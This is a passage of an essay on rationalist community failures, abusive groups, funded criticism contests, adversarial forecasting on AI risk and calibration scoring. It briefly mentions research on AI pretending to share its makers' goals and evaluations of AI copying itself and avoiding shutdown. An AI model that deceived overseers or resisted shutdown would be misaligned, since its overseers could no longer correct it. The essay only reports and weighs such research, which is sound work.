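Brennan's starkest example is the Zizians' version of decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, which held that one should always escalate when threatened. The idea has a respectable core. If everybody knows that a person will fight back at any cost, nobody gains by threatening that person. Say, with invented numbers, that giving in to a threat costs 1 and fighting costs 100. If a policy of always fighting deters a fraction *d* of threats, it is cheaper than giving in only when

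100 × (1 − *d*) < 1

so it has to deter more than 99 threats in every 100. It deters nobody who hasn't heard of it, and a police officer at a traffic stop probably hasn't. A philosopher who gets this wrong in a seminar has lost an argument, but rationalists admire "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on whatever one's beliefs imply.

Leverage's theory caused harm more gradually. Researchers charted how a person's goals and beliefs were connected, and practised "belief reporting", in which someone firmly intended to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. A person who reported not loving their partner might end the relationship, even though they were only briefly irritated. When the theory turned out to be incomplete, researchers tried bodywork and other New Age practices, and began to think that mental processes could pass from one person to another through tiny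 facial expressions. They called these processes demons, at first as a metaphor, but eventually people had to work around someone's beliefs about magic even to decide whose turn it was to get groceries.

Dill taught that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves and others. He would analyze any choice an outsider made until he found a hidden motive, usually sex for men and resources for women. One former member thought this teaching was the worst harm Black Lotus did, worse than the drugs or the sexual violations, and took a long time to learn to trust people again.

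These accounts deserve weight, but interviewees who joined a movement devoted to ideas are likely to blame ideas when things go wrong. Some of what they described was plain manipulation. When a follower objected to Dill's behaviour, Dill would ask several others to talk to the objector. If three told Dill that he was in the wrong and the fourth agreed with him, he sent the fourth. If each follower independently has a one-in-four chance of siding with Dill, he has a 68% chance (1 − 0.75⁴) of finding at least one supporter among four followers, and a 90% chance among eight. The objector hears a sincere opinion from a friend and never learns that the others thought Dill was wrong. This tactic doesn't require a doctrine, though a doctrine that explains away outsiders' opinions helps.

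Snyder's case is Brennan's best evidence on the other side. He seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so she had hardly any chance to coerce him. If a jury finds that he killed Lind, LaSota's ideas may have been enough to motivate him. But Lind was the main witness in the case against several Zizians, so even a conviction would not prove that decision theory was the motive.

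### What members did all day

Brennan learned most from asking people what daily life in their group was like. People from the bad groups remembered talking endlessly about psychology and one another, including tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip meant that someone intended to let down their comrades. People from Benton House and similar groups remembered learning to drive, getting a first programming job, or scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok.

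The same difference appeared inside Leverage, whose research groups shared a founder and many ideas. Groups with a practical aim, such as launching a cryptocurrency, tended to stay fairly normal. Members thought of the groups that held marathon "debugging" sessions as cultier. In those groups, a trainer might spend six hours breaking someone down and then lie awake with panic attacks from her own sessions. This is the most useful comparison in the article because the groups had so much else in common. But it doesn't prove that the groups' activities caused the difference, since steadier people may have preferred the practical projects, or the leaders may have put them there.

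An outside task probably helps because other people can see when it fails, as when a program doesn't run. A theory about a housemate's hidden intentions can't be checked this way, and five hours of discussion can make any quarrel feel both important and impossible to resolve. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) had an outside check even though it develops psychological techniques. It mostly tested them on outside volunteers for about an hour each, and dropped those that didn't seem to leave people happier and better off.

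Isolation made the problems at Leverage worse. Leverage supplied many of its researchers with work, housing, meals, therapy and friends, and even handled their mail. This looked kind and saved money, but some researchers were helpless when they left. Research groups kept their work secret from one another, so the healthy groups could not see what was happening in the others. The wider community unintentionally added to the isolation, because researchers who had to defend Leverage at every party stopped attending.

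Yudkowsky's warnings barely addressed most of this, and his advice to be slow to expel people might even have made things worse. Leverage was reluctant to fire anyone, and it moved people between research groups even when its theory was harming them or they were harming others.

High stakes also gave leaders power over their followers. Several interviewees thought consequentialism, the view that an act is right if it has the best results, was among the riskier ideas to take seriously. Dill persuaded some followers that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, so no amount of their time, money or care was too much to give him. The same reasoning can justify any sacrifice for someone who claims to be close to saving the world. Many rationalists expect AI to cause human extinction unless somebody makes a heroic effort, and most of them lack the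 skills to work on the problem. Brennan thinks this leaves some of them willing to do anything to become useful, including submitting to gruelling sessions on their own faults.

### Accounts from former insiders

Zoe Curzi, who had worked at Leverage, published *My Experience with Leverage Research* in October 2021. She described long sessions in which trainers probed members' minds, a conviction that the group had a unique plan to save the world, and distress that lasted well after she left. Two months later, another former member, Cathleen, responded with *In Defense of Attempting Hard Things*, which objected to the public picture of Leverage and defended attempting something so ambitious. The two accounts need not conflict, since Brennan's interviewees said that one Leverage research group could be miserable while another was nearly ordinary.

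Within days of Curzi's account, Taylor posted *My Experience at and Around MIRI and CFAR* on LessWrong. She had worked at MIRI, and in 2017 she had a psychotic episode and spent time in hospital. She argued that MIRI and CFAR, the community's central institutions, had parallels to much of what Curzi described, including secrecy about research and a belief that a few people there might decide the fate of the world.

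The post drew hundreds of comments. Some readers thought the comparison with Leverage blurred two different cases. Scott Alexander replied that Taylor had left out the influence of a separate social circle, which he connected with several psychotic episodes. He later added that the man he had placed at its centre disputed this. MIRI's secrecy is documented, since it announced in 2018 that it would keep most new research private by default. It is much harder to establish whether the secrecy made anyone ill, because psychosis often begins in early adulthood and a community with thousands of young members will see some cases whatever its institutions do.

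Oliver Habryka, who runs the company behind LessWrong and Lighthaven, proposed a more general explanation in *My Tentative Best Guess on How EAs and Rationalists Sometimes Turn Crazy* (2023). He thinks that people mostly go to extremes because they want to fit in:

1. A fairly normal group forms around a demanding standard, such as doing as much good as possible.
2. Members who seem to live up to the standard gain respect, and the others risk losing their place.
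3. Insecure members therefore make bigger and bigger displays of devotion.
4. People who find this too much leave, so the average devotion of those who remain goes up, and the competition starts again from a higher level.

The last step is Yudkowsky's evaporative cooling. Habryka adds that the remaining members keep growing more extreme because they fear being the next to fall short. He estimated that most people, perhaps nine in ten, would adopt extreme beliefs or take part in something very immoral under the right social pressure. He gave his whole theory at most about even odds of explaining cases such as Leverage, the Zizians and the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a prominent effective altruist.

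Habryka's explanation fits Leverage better than it fits Snyder. Brennan's interviewees said that no single villain ran Leverage's worst research groups and that everyone in them was both victim and perpetrator, which is roughly what would happen if members were competing to prove their devotion. Snyder mostly read a blog, so he had little group to impress. The two theories also imply different precautions. If beliefs are to blame, members should check arguments more carefully, but if Habryka is right, it matters more that they have friends outside the group and another job they could go to, because people who can manage without their place in the group have less reason to compete for it.

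### The missing base rate

The abusive groups may need no special explanation. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". Abusive workplaces, rape and murder happen in other communities too, and reporters pay more attention when the people involved have an elaborate philosophy.

Testing this requires a rate:

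rate = harmful groups / (people in the community × years)

Counting the three groups above over fifteen years gives a rate of 4 harmful groups per 100,000 people per year if the community has 5,000 people, or 0.4 if it has 50,000. Both sizes are defensible because there is no agreed definition of who counts as a rationalist. The estimate is also uncertain because three is a very small count. If such groups form independently and at random, a community that produced three in fifteen years could easily have a long-run average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 per fifteen years. Nobody has counted the small abusive groups among, say, start-up employees, graduate students or Burning Man campers, so there is no rate to compare this one with.

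Even the killings don't settle the question. If the prosecutors are right, Zizians killed four people. In a community of 10,000 over fifteen years, that is about 2.7 killings per 100,000 people per year, compared with roughly 5 for the United States as a whole. The comparison is too favourable to rationalists, because many of them are educated professionals in safe neighbourhoods, and such people very rarely kill anyone. But all four deaths trace back to one tiny group, so a rate calculated from them is weak evidence either way.

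Without a known rate, three abusive groups don't prove that rationalism breeds cults or that Yudkowsky's warnings had no effect, since there might have been six without the warnings. The groups do show that studying cults and biases doesn't make someone immune. And even if rationalists turn out to be only about as likely as other people to form abusive groups, that would embarrass a movement whose founding essays promised to make people think much better than average.

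Brennan's findings about daily life are useful even without a base rate, because they compare some rationalist groups with others. Most of the article's advice is based on them. Brennan advises individuals to be wary of any group that spends many tense hours discussing its members' feelings, to keep work, housing and therapy separate, to have several friends who aren't rationalists, and to choose projects that can visibly fail. Brennan also advises them to be especially suspicious of any long, abstract argument that it is acceptable to hurt somebody. The advice for the community is to be honest about how few people will get jobs in AI safety, to stop treating everyone else's life as pointless, and to stay in touch with friends who have joined a worrying group without making them defend it.

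### Candour after the harm

Rationalists have written about these failures at length, often under their own names. After women published accusations against Dill in 2018, CFAR admitted in a statement, *CFAR's Mistakes Regarding Brent*, that it had handled the matter badly. LessWrong hosted Taylor's accusations against the organisations at the centre of its community, and Asterisk published Brennan's article.

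An apology after exposure is weak evidence that a movement is healthy, because churches and companies that deceive themselves also apologise when they are caught. Publishing a former insider's case against the movement's most admired institutions is better evidence, as was letting LessWrong members criticise Yudkowsky using his own warnings.

The timing is less impressive, since Curzi wrote two years after Leverage had broken up and Taylor four years after her stay in hospital. Much of the candour came from people who had suffered the harm, when those in charge could no longer prevent it. If a safeguard had worked, a housemate, donor or employer would have stepped in while the group still existed.

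It is also unclear how much practices have changed. According to Brennan, CFAR used to blur the line between designing lessons, managing staff and giving therapy, and apparently does so less now. But in 2025 Brennan still had to suggest that rationalists "consider talking about" ethical injunctions, which are rules against doing certain things even when one has an excellent argument for doing them. Yudkowsky had written an essay on these in 2008, and it is in the Sequences. Outsiders could measure some of the change by asking how many rationalist organisations still house their own staff, how many let managers act as therapists, and whether either number has fallen since Leverage closed.

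## Paying for criticism and publishing it

Most of the frank accounts of Leverage came out after the group had broken up. A movement that wants to hear about its mistakes sooner can ask people to criticize its beliefs, publish what they write and pay for the best of it. Rationalists, effective altruists and their funders have done this several times, once with a top prize of $1.5 million.

Self-deceiving groups can hold contests too, so whether a group's beliefs or spending changed afterward is better evidence. The target of the criticism also matters, because a charity can admit that its accounts are sloppy and stay just as sure of its mission. Criticism of methods is therefore weak evidence about whether the fear of AI is a faith.

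### Noticing the skulls

Some rationalists think they took in the usual criticisms long ago. In *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls* (2017), Scott Alexander imagines a critic who has read no economics but complains that economists think everyone is perfectly rational and that they missed the housing crash. Alexander's impression is that economists came up with most of these complaints themselves, to use against their elders, and that the public picked them up later. He thinks rationalists are in the same position when critics tell them that nobody is perfectly rational, that Spock is a bad role model, that "rational" plans for society have ended in disaster, or that rationality is a sort of religion. He replies that rationalists have worried about these things from the beginning and that many of them keep public lists of their past mistakes. The skulls in his title are those of earlier movements.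 He says rationalists have noticed them, though he still expects to make new and terrible mistakes of his own.

The first reader to comment accused Alexander of attacking a straw man. The reader understood the writer Will Wilkinson, one of the critics Alexander had linked to, to be making a different point, that getting the right answer to everything is usually the wrong goal. Alexander said he had answered Wilkinson on Twitter, and that plenty of people do make the weaker criticisms.

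Another reader, who sided with Alexander, distinguished what rationalists do from what they have discussed and are aware of, but this distinction weakens Alexander's case. A doctor can stop bleeding patients after learning about the history of blood-letting, but nobody can stop favouring their own side just by learning that people do it. The Sequences' warnings about cults did not keep their readers out of Leverage. Alexander partly concedes this when he mentions mistakes that resemble Hofstadter's law, which is that a job takes longer than you expect even when you allow for the law.

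His list of stock criticisms also omits AI, though the movement's belief that AI may kill everyone is probably the one outsiders find strangest. A reader soon brought this up, but the post contains no answer.

### Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute

Five years earlier, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, had criticized the main organization devoted to that belief. On 11 May 2012, he posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on LessWrong, the forum that the institute's co-founder had started. He wrote that the institute's claims about the importance of its work were wrong and badly argued, and that the work might even make an AI catastrophe more likely. He also doubted that it had the right staff and structure for the job.

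Karnofsky rejected the common argument that even a small chance of the institute being right would justify donating to it. If a gift has one chance in a million of saving eight billion people, the expected number of lives saved is 8,000, which few charities can match. But any prophet can get the same result by claiming that enough lives are at stake. Karnofsky pointed out that the institute's own representatives asked for support only if its arguments were strong and it was run well.

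Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, read a draft of Karnofsky's critique and said its complaints were either correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. He put Karnofsky's argument about "tool" AI, which offers people information or plans without acting on them, in the second group. Karnofsky counted this admission in the institute's favour. A LessWrong member who called the critique excellent started *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, a plan to discuss each objection separately so that none was overlooked. Under Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, a reader observed that the institute could hardly raise money with tricks that work on the gullible, since part of its mission was to make people less gullible.

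Muehlhauser announced "comprehensive changes". By October 2013 the institute had become MIRI, and Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records that Muehlhauser and two colleagues handled administration and research workshops while Yudkowsky was to write up open problems in designing safe AI. Not all of the changes were due to the critique, since Karnofsky himself had noted that new leaders were already working on some of the faults. The institute did not change its opinion of the danger from AI.

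The institute could have lost donors over this episode and had no control over the verdict. That makes the episode better evidence than most prize contests, although Karnofsky could have published elsewhere if LessWrong had turned him away.

Karnofsky eventually changed his position more than the institute did. Ten years later he was helping to run Open Philanthropy and arguing for the importance of AI. He had started as a sceptic with no stake in the cause, so his change of mind is some evidence for the worry about AI. The evidence would be stronger if he had not spent much of that decade working among people who shared the worry.

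### A contest with 341 entries

In 2022 effective altruists offered money for criticism of their whole movement. *Announcing a contest*, the notice for the EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest, promised $100,000 and set a deadline of 1 September. The organisers received 341 entries and gave $120,000 to 31 of them. Several judges had ties to the Centre for Effective Altruism.

The largest prize, $25,000, went to Alex Bates, a relative outsider who rebuilt GiveWell's model of how much good its charities do and showed that it did not properly account for uncertainty. But an entry that won only $1,000 had a clearer effect on spending. Joel McGuire, Samuel Dupret and Michael Plant argued that GiveWell overrated programmes that treat parasitic worms, because its model underestimated how much the benefits fade over time. GiveWell agreed that its model should change, and said that an earlier change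 would have redirected between $2 million and $8 million in grants. Its willingness to publish that figure suggests that it sincerely welcomed criticism.

However, the correction was about deworming, not AI. None of the public winning entries was mainly an argument that AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Jennifer Lin came closest, winning $20,000 for questioning the assumptions behind a standard forecast of when human-level AI will arrive. The contest covered all of effective altruism, so the lack of such a winner may only reflect what people chose to write about.

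The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the contest's rules discouraged deep criticism. In *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* (2022), he praised the organisers for paying critics at all, but said they wanted attacks on tactics and took the movement's framework for granted. The judges said they would look for "constructive" entries that recommended a realistic action. Mowshowitz saw this as a familiar way to suppress bad news, because people who see a problem but have no solution keep quiet. He listed 21 assumptions he thought the movement treats as settled, among them utilitarianism, the duty to convert others and the importance of existential risk. The judges gave him a $1,000 prize, though many of them disagreed with his list. He rejected 13 of the assumptions outright, but called the one about existential risk "super important".

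One judge read 170 entries and found that most made the same points, some of which critics had been making since 2011. This could mean that the movement ignores its critics or, as Alexander would say, that the critics don't read. The judge planned a public "bug tracker" of valid criticisms. If it also recorded fixes, it would answer the objection to Alexander's post, because outsiders could compare the number of faults rationalists have noticed with the number they have fixed.

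The entry that now looks most important won no prize. It warned that the movement depended on very rich donors such as Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, and that one of the movement's main organisations had praised him while taking his money. A judge later listed it among the entries that had deserved attention but missed the final cut. FTX went bankrupt in November, weeks after the organisers announced the winners. The entry looks more prescient in hindsight than it was, since any set of 341 criticisms will contain something apt whatever goes wrong, and its author had warned of bias rather than fraud. Still, Bankman-Fried's importance as a donor was public knowledge, and a reader of the winners' announcement had asked why nobody was looking into where the money came from.

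### Putting a price on a change of mind

Bankman-Fried's money also paid for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of FTX. In September 2022 the fund announced that it might be spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a mistake. It thought it possible that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow", and equally possible that it should be spending more. So it published its probabilities and offered to pay anyone who could shift them. Nick Beckstead, who led the contest, supplied the probabilities and described them as fair betting odds. In the table, AGI means AI that could transform the economy as much as cheap machines able to do any human job.

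| Claim | Published probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity loses control of it and dies out or loses most of its potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | no such prize |

Bayes' rule shows how strong a winning argument had to be. To bring the first probability down from 15% to 7%, a sceptic needed evidence that was likelier if the claim was false than if it was true, by a factor of

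(0.15 / 0.85) ÷ (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 2.3

To win the larger prize, a sceptic had to shift the fund's odds by a factor of about 5.7. People arguing that the fund should worry more had a harder task, because they needed a factor of about 3.1 for the smaller prize and 17 for the larger. A group protecting its fears would more likely have made the sceptic's task harder.

Because the fund stated its beliefs in advance, it could not claim afterwards that it had agreed with its critics all along. But its own staff would still decide whether they had been persuaded, and they could keep the money by refusing to change their minds. The fund tried to limit this problem with a panel of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. If the panel thought someone had earned one of the big prizes and the fund disagreed, the fund would pay that person at least $200,000, with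 a limit of one such payment per category.

FTX collapsed before the December deadline, the fund's team resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid out. As a result, nobody found out whether the offer would have worked. It is some evidence of sincerity, but paying the prizes would have been stronger evidence.

Open Philanthropy (2023) called its AI Worldviews Contest the "spiritual successor" to the fund's competition. It offered $225,000 to six winners, and an entry no longer had to move anybody's probability by a set amount. It could also win by clarifying a concept or by identifying a point on which the disagreement turned. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 entries. These were the winners:

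- **$50,000 each:** Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that financial markets do not expect transformative AI within thirty years. Quintin Pope argued that human evolution gives no reason to expect an AI's abilities to leap suddenly beyond its makers' control.
- **$37,500 each:** David Wheaton put the chance that an AI would, by default, pretend to share its makers' goals at under 1%. Zach Freitas-Groff estimated the risk of an AI takeover from the record of comparable events.
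- **$25,000 each:** Michael Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe. Bates, the winner of the earlier contest, argued that properly accounting for uncertainty makes the risk look smaller.

Unlike the winners in 2022, these entries directly challenged the core claim. The markets paper argues that people who expect to be either very rich or dead in twenty years have little reason to save, so interest rates should already be high if investors expected either outcome. Several readers were surprised that it won. One said it was already obvious that investors weren't expecting human-level AI. Another reader defended the paper, saying that people with a lot of money at stake have a strong incentive to be right.

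A reader asked how much less worried Open Philanthropy was after the contest. Schukraft answered that its staff held varied opinions and that the entries had not changed the judges' views "a ton". He did not find it odd that winners were more sceptical than the judges, since the contest had asked for the best challenges. Mowshowitz complained in the same discussion that nobody could tell which arguments the judges had found convincing, so most of the effort would be wasted.

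The main weakness of the contest as a safeguard is that a closed-minded funder would have paid the winners and carried on, just as an honest funder would have if it found the arguments weak. The judges could have shown the difference by publishing their probabilities before and after reading each entry. The contest cost Open Philanthropy $225,000, a small sum for a funder of its size, and put its AI grants at risk only if the judges chose to be persuaded.

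Rationalists have been less receptive to uninvited critics who reject the core claim. Alexander's 2026 reply to Steven Pinker, for instance, relied heavily on Pinker's record of underestimating AI. That record is a good reason to distrust Pinker about what AI will be able to do, but it doesn't show that very capable AI would kill everyone. By contrast, Asterisk published Ozy Brennan's article on the community's abusive groups. Rationalists seem more willing to hear that they have treated people badly than that they are wrong about AI, perhaps because they think only the first criticism is true.

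### Eight weeks of argument

Open Philanthropy also paid for a more demanding test whose result it could not choose. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 22 people in April and May 2023. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to describe each other's views fairly and to agree on what evidence would bring them closer.

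In an earlier tournament, the eleven sceptics had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 and had explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. Open Philanthropy's staff recommended some of them. The participants read, forecast and argued online for eight weeks, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

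"Existential catastrophe" in the table means extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. All figures are medians.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (asked at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| By 2100, AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work | 90% | 88% |
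| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Neither side changed its estimates much, and argument accounted for only part of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. Only one cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived.

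Similar stalemates occur outside AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the earlier tournament had not moved either side much. Academics who collaborate with their opponents don't often switch sides either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had tried it, and about 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

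Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two sides differed in what they trusted. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted long chains of theory. The concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals after humans arrived, and were more willing to follow an argument through several steps. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the cause of the disagreement, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

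One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to offer a theory, since precedent favours the sceptic. Another reader agreed that this was probably the explanation, but thought the result still looked bad for the concerned side, because a long argument that can't move clever people with good forecasting records probably isn't good enough. This reader added that AI safety researchers were less free to change their minds, since they would have to give up the belief that they may be the most important people in history and the "quasi-religious" sense of meaning that comes from stories of salvation and damnation, while a superforecaster who raises their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 2% loses almost nothing.

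The point about motives is fair, but the appeal to forecasting records is weaker than it sounds. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on 38 short-term questions from the earlier tournament that came due by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

The participants also had to say what would change their minds, which is harder to fake than a willingness to listen. They looked for "cruxes", questions with answers due by 2030 that would shift their estimates of catastrophe. A person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold once they know the answer, weighted by how likely each answer is:

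P(catastrophe) = P(yes) × P(catastrophe if yes) + P(no) × P(catastrophe if no)

The researchers give the example of a concerned participant at 25% who thinks a reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%, because the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the original 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25). Someone who says no answer would change their estimate holds it as a creed. At least half of the people on each side found a question about as informative as the one in the example, or more so.

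The best question for bringing the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer would either worry the sceptics or reassure the concerned, but by the participants' own numbers, it would narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Another highly informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Many participants on both sides, including superforecasters, were partly waiting to see whether their peers did. The researchers think the likelier explanation is that people expect trusted colleagues to change their minds only when surprising evidence appears, though they can't rule out conformity.

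## Calibration: scoring how well confidence matches results

Rationalists routinely write down a probability for an event before anyone knows the outcome, score it afterwards and adjust their confidence the next time. This exposes them to misses they can't argue away, such as giving a 90% chance to an election result that never happened. When the economist Tyler Cowen called the movement "just another kind of religion", the economics site Econlib (2017) cited Scott Alexander's yearly scoring of his own predictions in reply.

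### Curves and scores

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results. To draw a calibration curve, a forecaster groups past claims by their assigned probability and plots the share of each group that came true. If the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, the curve is a diagonal line, because 60% of the claims assigned 60% came true, as did 90% of those assigned 90%. If only 70% of the claims assigned 90% came true, the curve dips below the diagonal there, and the forecaster was overconfident.

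The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, reduces a whole record to one number. An outcome counts as 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to ten claims and seven come true. The seven hits add 0.01 each and the three misses add 0.81 each, so the score is (0.07 + 2.43) / 10, or 0.25, the same as always saying 50%. If the forecaster had said 70% each time, the score would have been 0.21.

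For a batch of claims that all got the same probability, the score splits into two parts:

(probability − share true)² + share true × (1 − share true)

In the example these are 0.04 and 0.21. The 0.04 is the penalty for bad calibration, which the forecaster could have avoided by saying 70%. The 0.21 would remain because the forecaster couldn't tell the seven true claims from the three false ones. Someone who could tell them apart would have scored close to 0. So a perfectly calibrated person may know very little about the subject.

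The same algebra shows why the score rewards honesty. Someone who believes a claim is 70% likely gets the best expected score by saying 70%, rather than by exaggerating or hedging. The logarithmic score also rewards honesty, but it penalizes confident wrong forecasts more heavily.

A calibration curve on its own is easy to fake. Someone who assigns 90% confidence to nine claims that are certainly true and one that is certainly false will have a perfect curve. The Brier score partly reveals the trick, since it comes to 0.09 when an honest forecaster would have scored 0. But a forecaster can still get a good Brier score by choosing only easy questions, so the results mean most when someone else has chosen them.

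### Keeping score in public

Alexander has scored a list of predictions for every year since 2014. He reported in *2020 Predictions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that 2020 was his worst year up to then. He turned each probability below 50% into a prediction of the opposite, so a 10% chance that something would happen became a 90% chance that it wouldn't.

| Probability given | Right | Share right |
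|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 of 9 | 22% |
| 60% | 8 of 16 | 50% |
| 70% | 15 of 21 | 71% |
| 80% | 14 of 22 | 64% |
| 90% | 16 of 19 | 84% |

These 87 predictions have a Brier score of about 0.22, a little better than the 0.25 he would have scored by giving every prediction a 50% chance. His readers argue that the 50% group is meaningless because one can phrase such a prediction either way. Without that group, he should have been right about 59 times out of 78 and was right 53 times. If the predictions were independent, a well-calibrated person would do that badly about one year in fifteen.

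The misses weren't independent, because Alexander traced most of them to two mistakes. He expected the Covid lockdowns to end much sooner than they did, and he didn't foresee his dispute with The New York Times. He wondered whether the strangeness of the year was an excuse. Someone who can't tell in advance which years will be strange should look slightly underconfident in normal years and badly overconfident in strange ones. He had been 4% underconfident in 2019 and was about 10% overconfident in 2020, and those figures would balance if two years in seven were as odd as 2020. The argument is fair, but any forecaster can make it after a bad year, and only a long record can show whether it's true.

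Alexander deserves credit for publishing a bad year, but he wrote the questions and judged the answers himself, and he blacked out about a quarter of the list because those predictions concerned his private life. An Econlib reader who looked at the earlier lists suspected that he was just learning to make fewer predictions. More important for the religion charge, none of the visible predictions for 2020 was about AI. They were about coronavirus deaths, elections, the price of bitcoin, his weight, and who would still be living in his group house.

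In *5 Year Predictions* (2023), the blogger Bayesian Investor competed with forecasts Alexander had made in 2018 and thought his own had done slightly worse. Another blogger, who goes through Alexander's list each year and says which numbers to bet against, argues in *Evaluating 2021 ACX Predictions* that calibration is only a small part of predicting well. That follows from the two-part formula above. But calibration is often the only part a person can check, because many questions, such as whether you'd be happier in another job, have no market price or rival forecast to beat.

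People without a blog can log their predictions on sites such as PredictionBook and Fatebook. Metaculus provides a stricter test because forecasters don't judge their own results or need to write the questions. It publishes questions about world events, takes probabilities from anyone, and scores them when the outcome is known.

People also test their calibration with games. *The Scout Mindset*, a book by Julia Galef, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), has a quiz in which readers judge statements true or false and circle their confidence in each answer. jes (2025) worked through the quiz in a public notebook, *Calibration practice*, and was 75% sure that the elephant is not the world's largest mammal. *Survey of 2018 EA Survey* describes how 35 people guessed the results of the 2018 survey of effective altruists before their release, giving ranges they thought 80% likely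 to contain the answer.

Practicing calibration is less common than its reputation suggests. In LessWrong's 2024 reader survey, 26% of the 196 people who answered the question said they were not at all comfortable using calibration as a skill. Only about one in ten respondents said without qualification that they were members of the forecasting community.

### Are members better calibrated?

LessWrong's surveys have tested its readers' calibration for years, and the early results were rather poor. In 2012 the organiser asked readers what year Thomas Bayes was born and how sure they were of their answer. Only 17% of those who said they were 50% sure were right. In the comments on *2012 survey results*, one reader asked, "What are we even doing here?" if members had not overcome the one bias that is easy to measure and train away.

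Others replied that you can learn almost nothing about calibration from a single question, however many people answer it. Bayes's essay was published after his death, so everyone who reasoned from its date was wrong in the same direction. People look overconfident on a hard question and underconfident on an easy one, even if each of them is perfectly calibrated across all the questions they face. The organiser of the 2024 survey had the same problem with a question about the number of railway stations in Tokyo. The right answer was 882. On average, people thought there was a 20% chance that their guess was within a tenth of that number, but none of the roughly 240 people who answered was that close.

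The 2014 survey was a much better test of calibration because it had ten questions, on subjects from Norse gods to the densest planet. A later analysis covered the 1,141 people who filled in all the answers and probabilities properly. On average, they expected to get 4.79 right and got 4.40. The table shows that gap for several overlapping groups.

| Group | People | Overconfidence, in questions out of ten |
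|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,141 | 0.39 |
| Regularly active in person | 171 | 0.26 |
| Had read the Sequences | 357 | 0.23 |
| Had attended a CFAR workshop | 91 | 0.15 |
| Top quarter on a test such as the SAT | 260 | 0.15 |
| At least 1,000 karma points on LessWrong | 127 | 0.14 |

People with closer ties to the community were better calibrated. Workshop graduates, for example, got slightly fewer questions right than everyone else (4.27) but also expected to get fewer right. The effect is small, though. A scale combining nine kinds of involvement had a correlation of −0.085 with overconfidence, which accounts for less than 1% of the differences between people. Those with high test scores did as well as the workshop graduates, so the community may attract people who were already well calibrated. The results also depend on marking, since counting misspelled answers as wrong would have raised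 the average overconfidence from 0.39 to 0.54.

A smaller test gave weak evidence in the same direction. The organiser of the 2024 survey scored answers to six probability questions from 2023, including whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 by the end of 2024 and whether the Dow Jones index would rise. The 80 people who had answered all six had an average Brier score of 0.213. The 39 who had been in the community for more than five years averaged 0.202, while the 35 who had read nearly all the Sequences averaged 0.212, no better than the rest. The best scorer had read less than a quarter of the Sequences, and the worst had read all or nearly all of them. Chance could easily produce the differences between groups this small, and the organiser did not trust them.

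The evidence mainly lacks a comparison group of outsiders who answered the same questions. The analyst of the 2014 data had the impression that a gap of four percentage points was smaller than overconfidence research usually finds, but had no figures available. Alexander's reader surveys could provide firmer evidence. About 8,000 people a year took them between 2018 and 2020, compared with 279 who took LessWrong's in 2024. Asking 8,000 readers and a paid sample of the public even ten general-knowledge questions, with a probability for each answer, would resolve much of the uncertainty.

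### Can anyone teach it?

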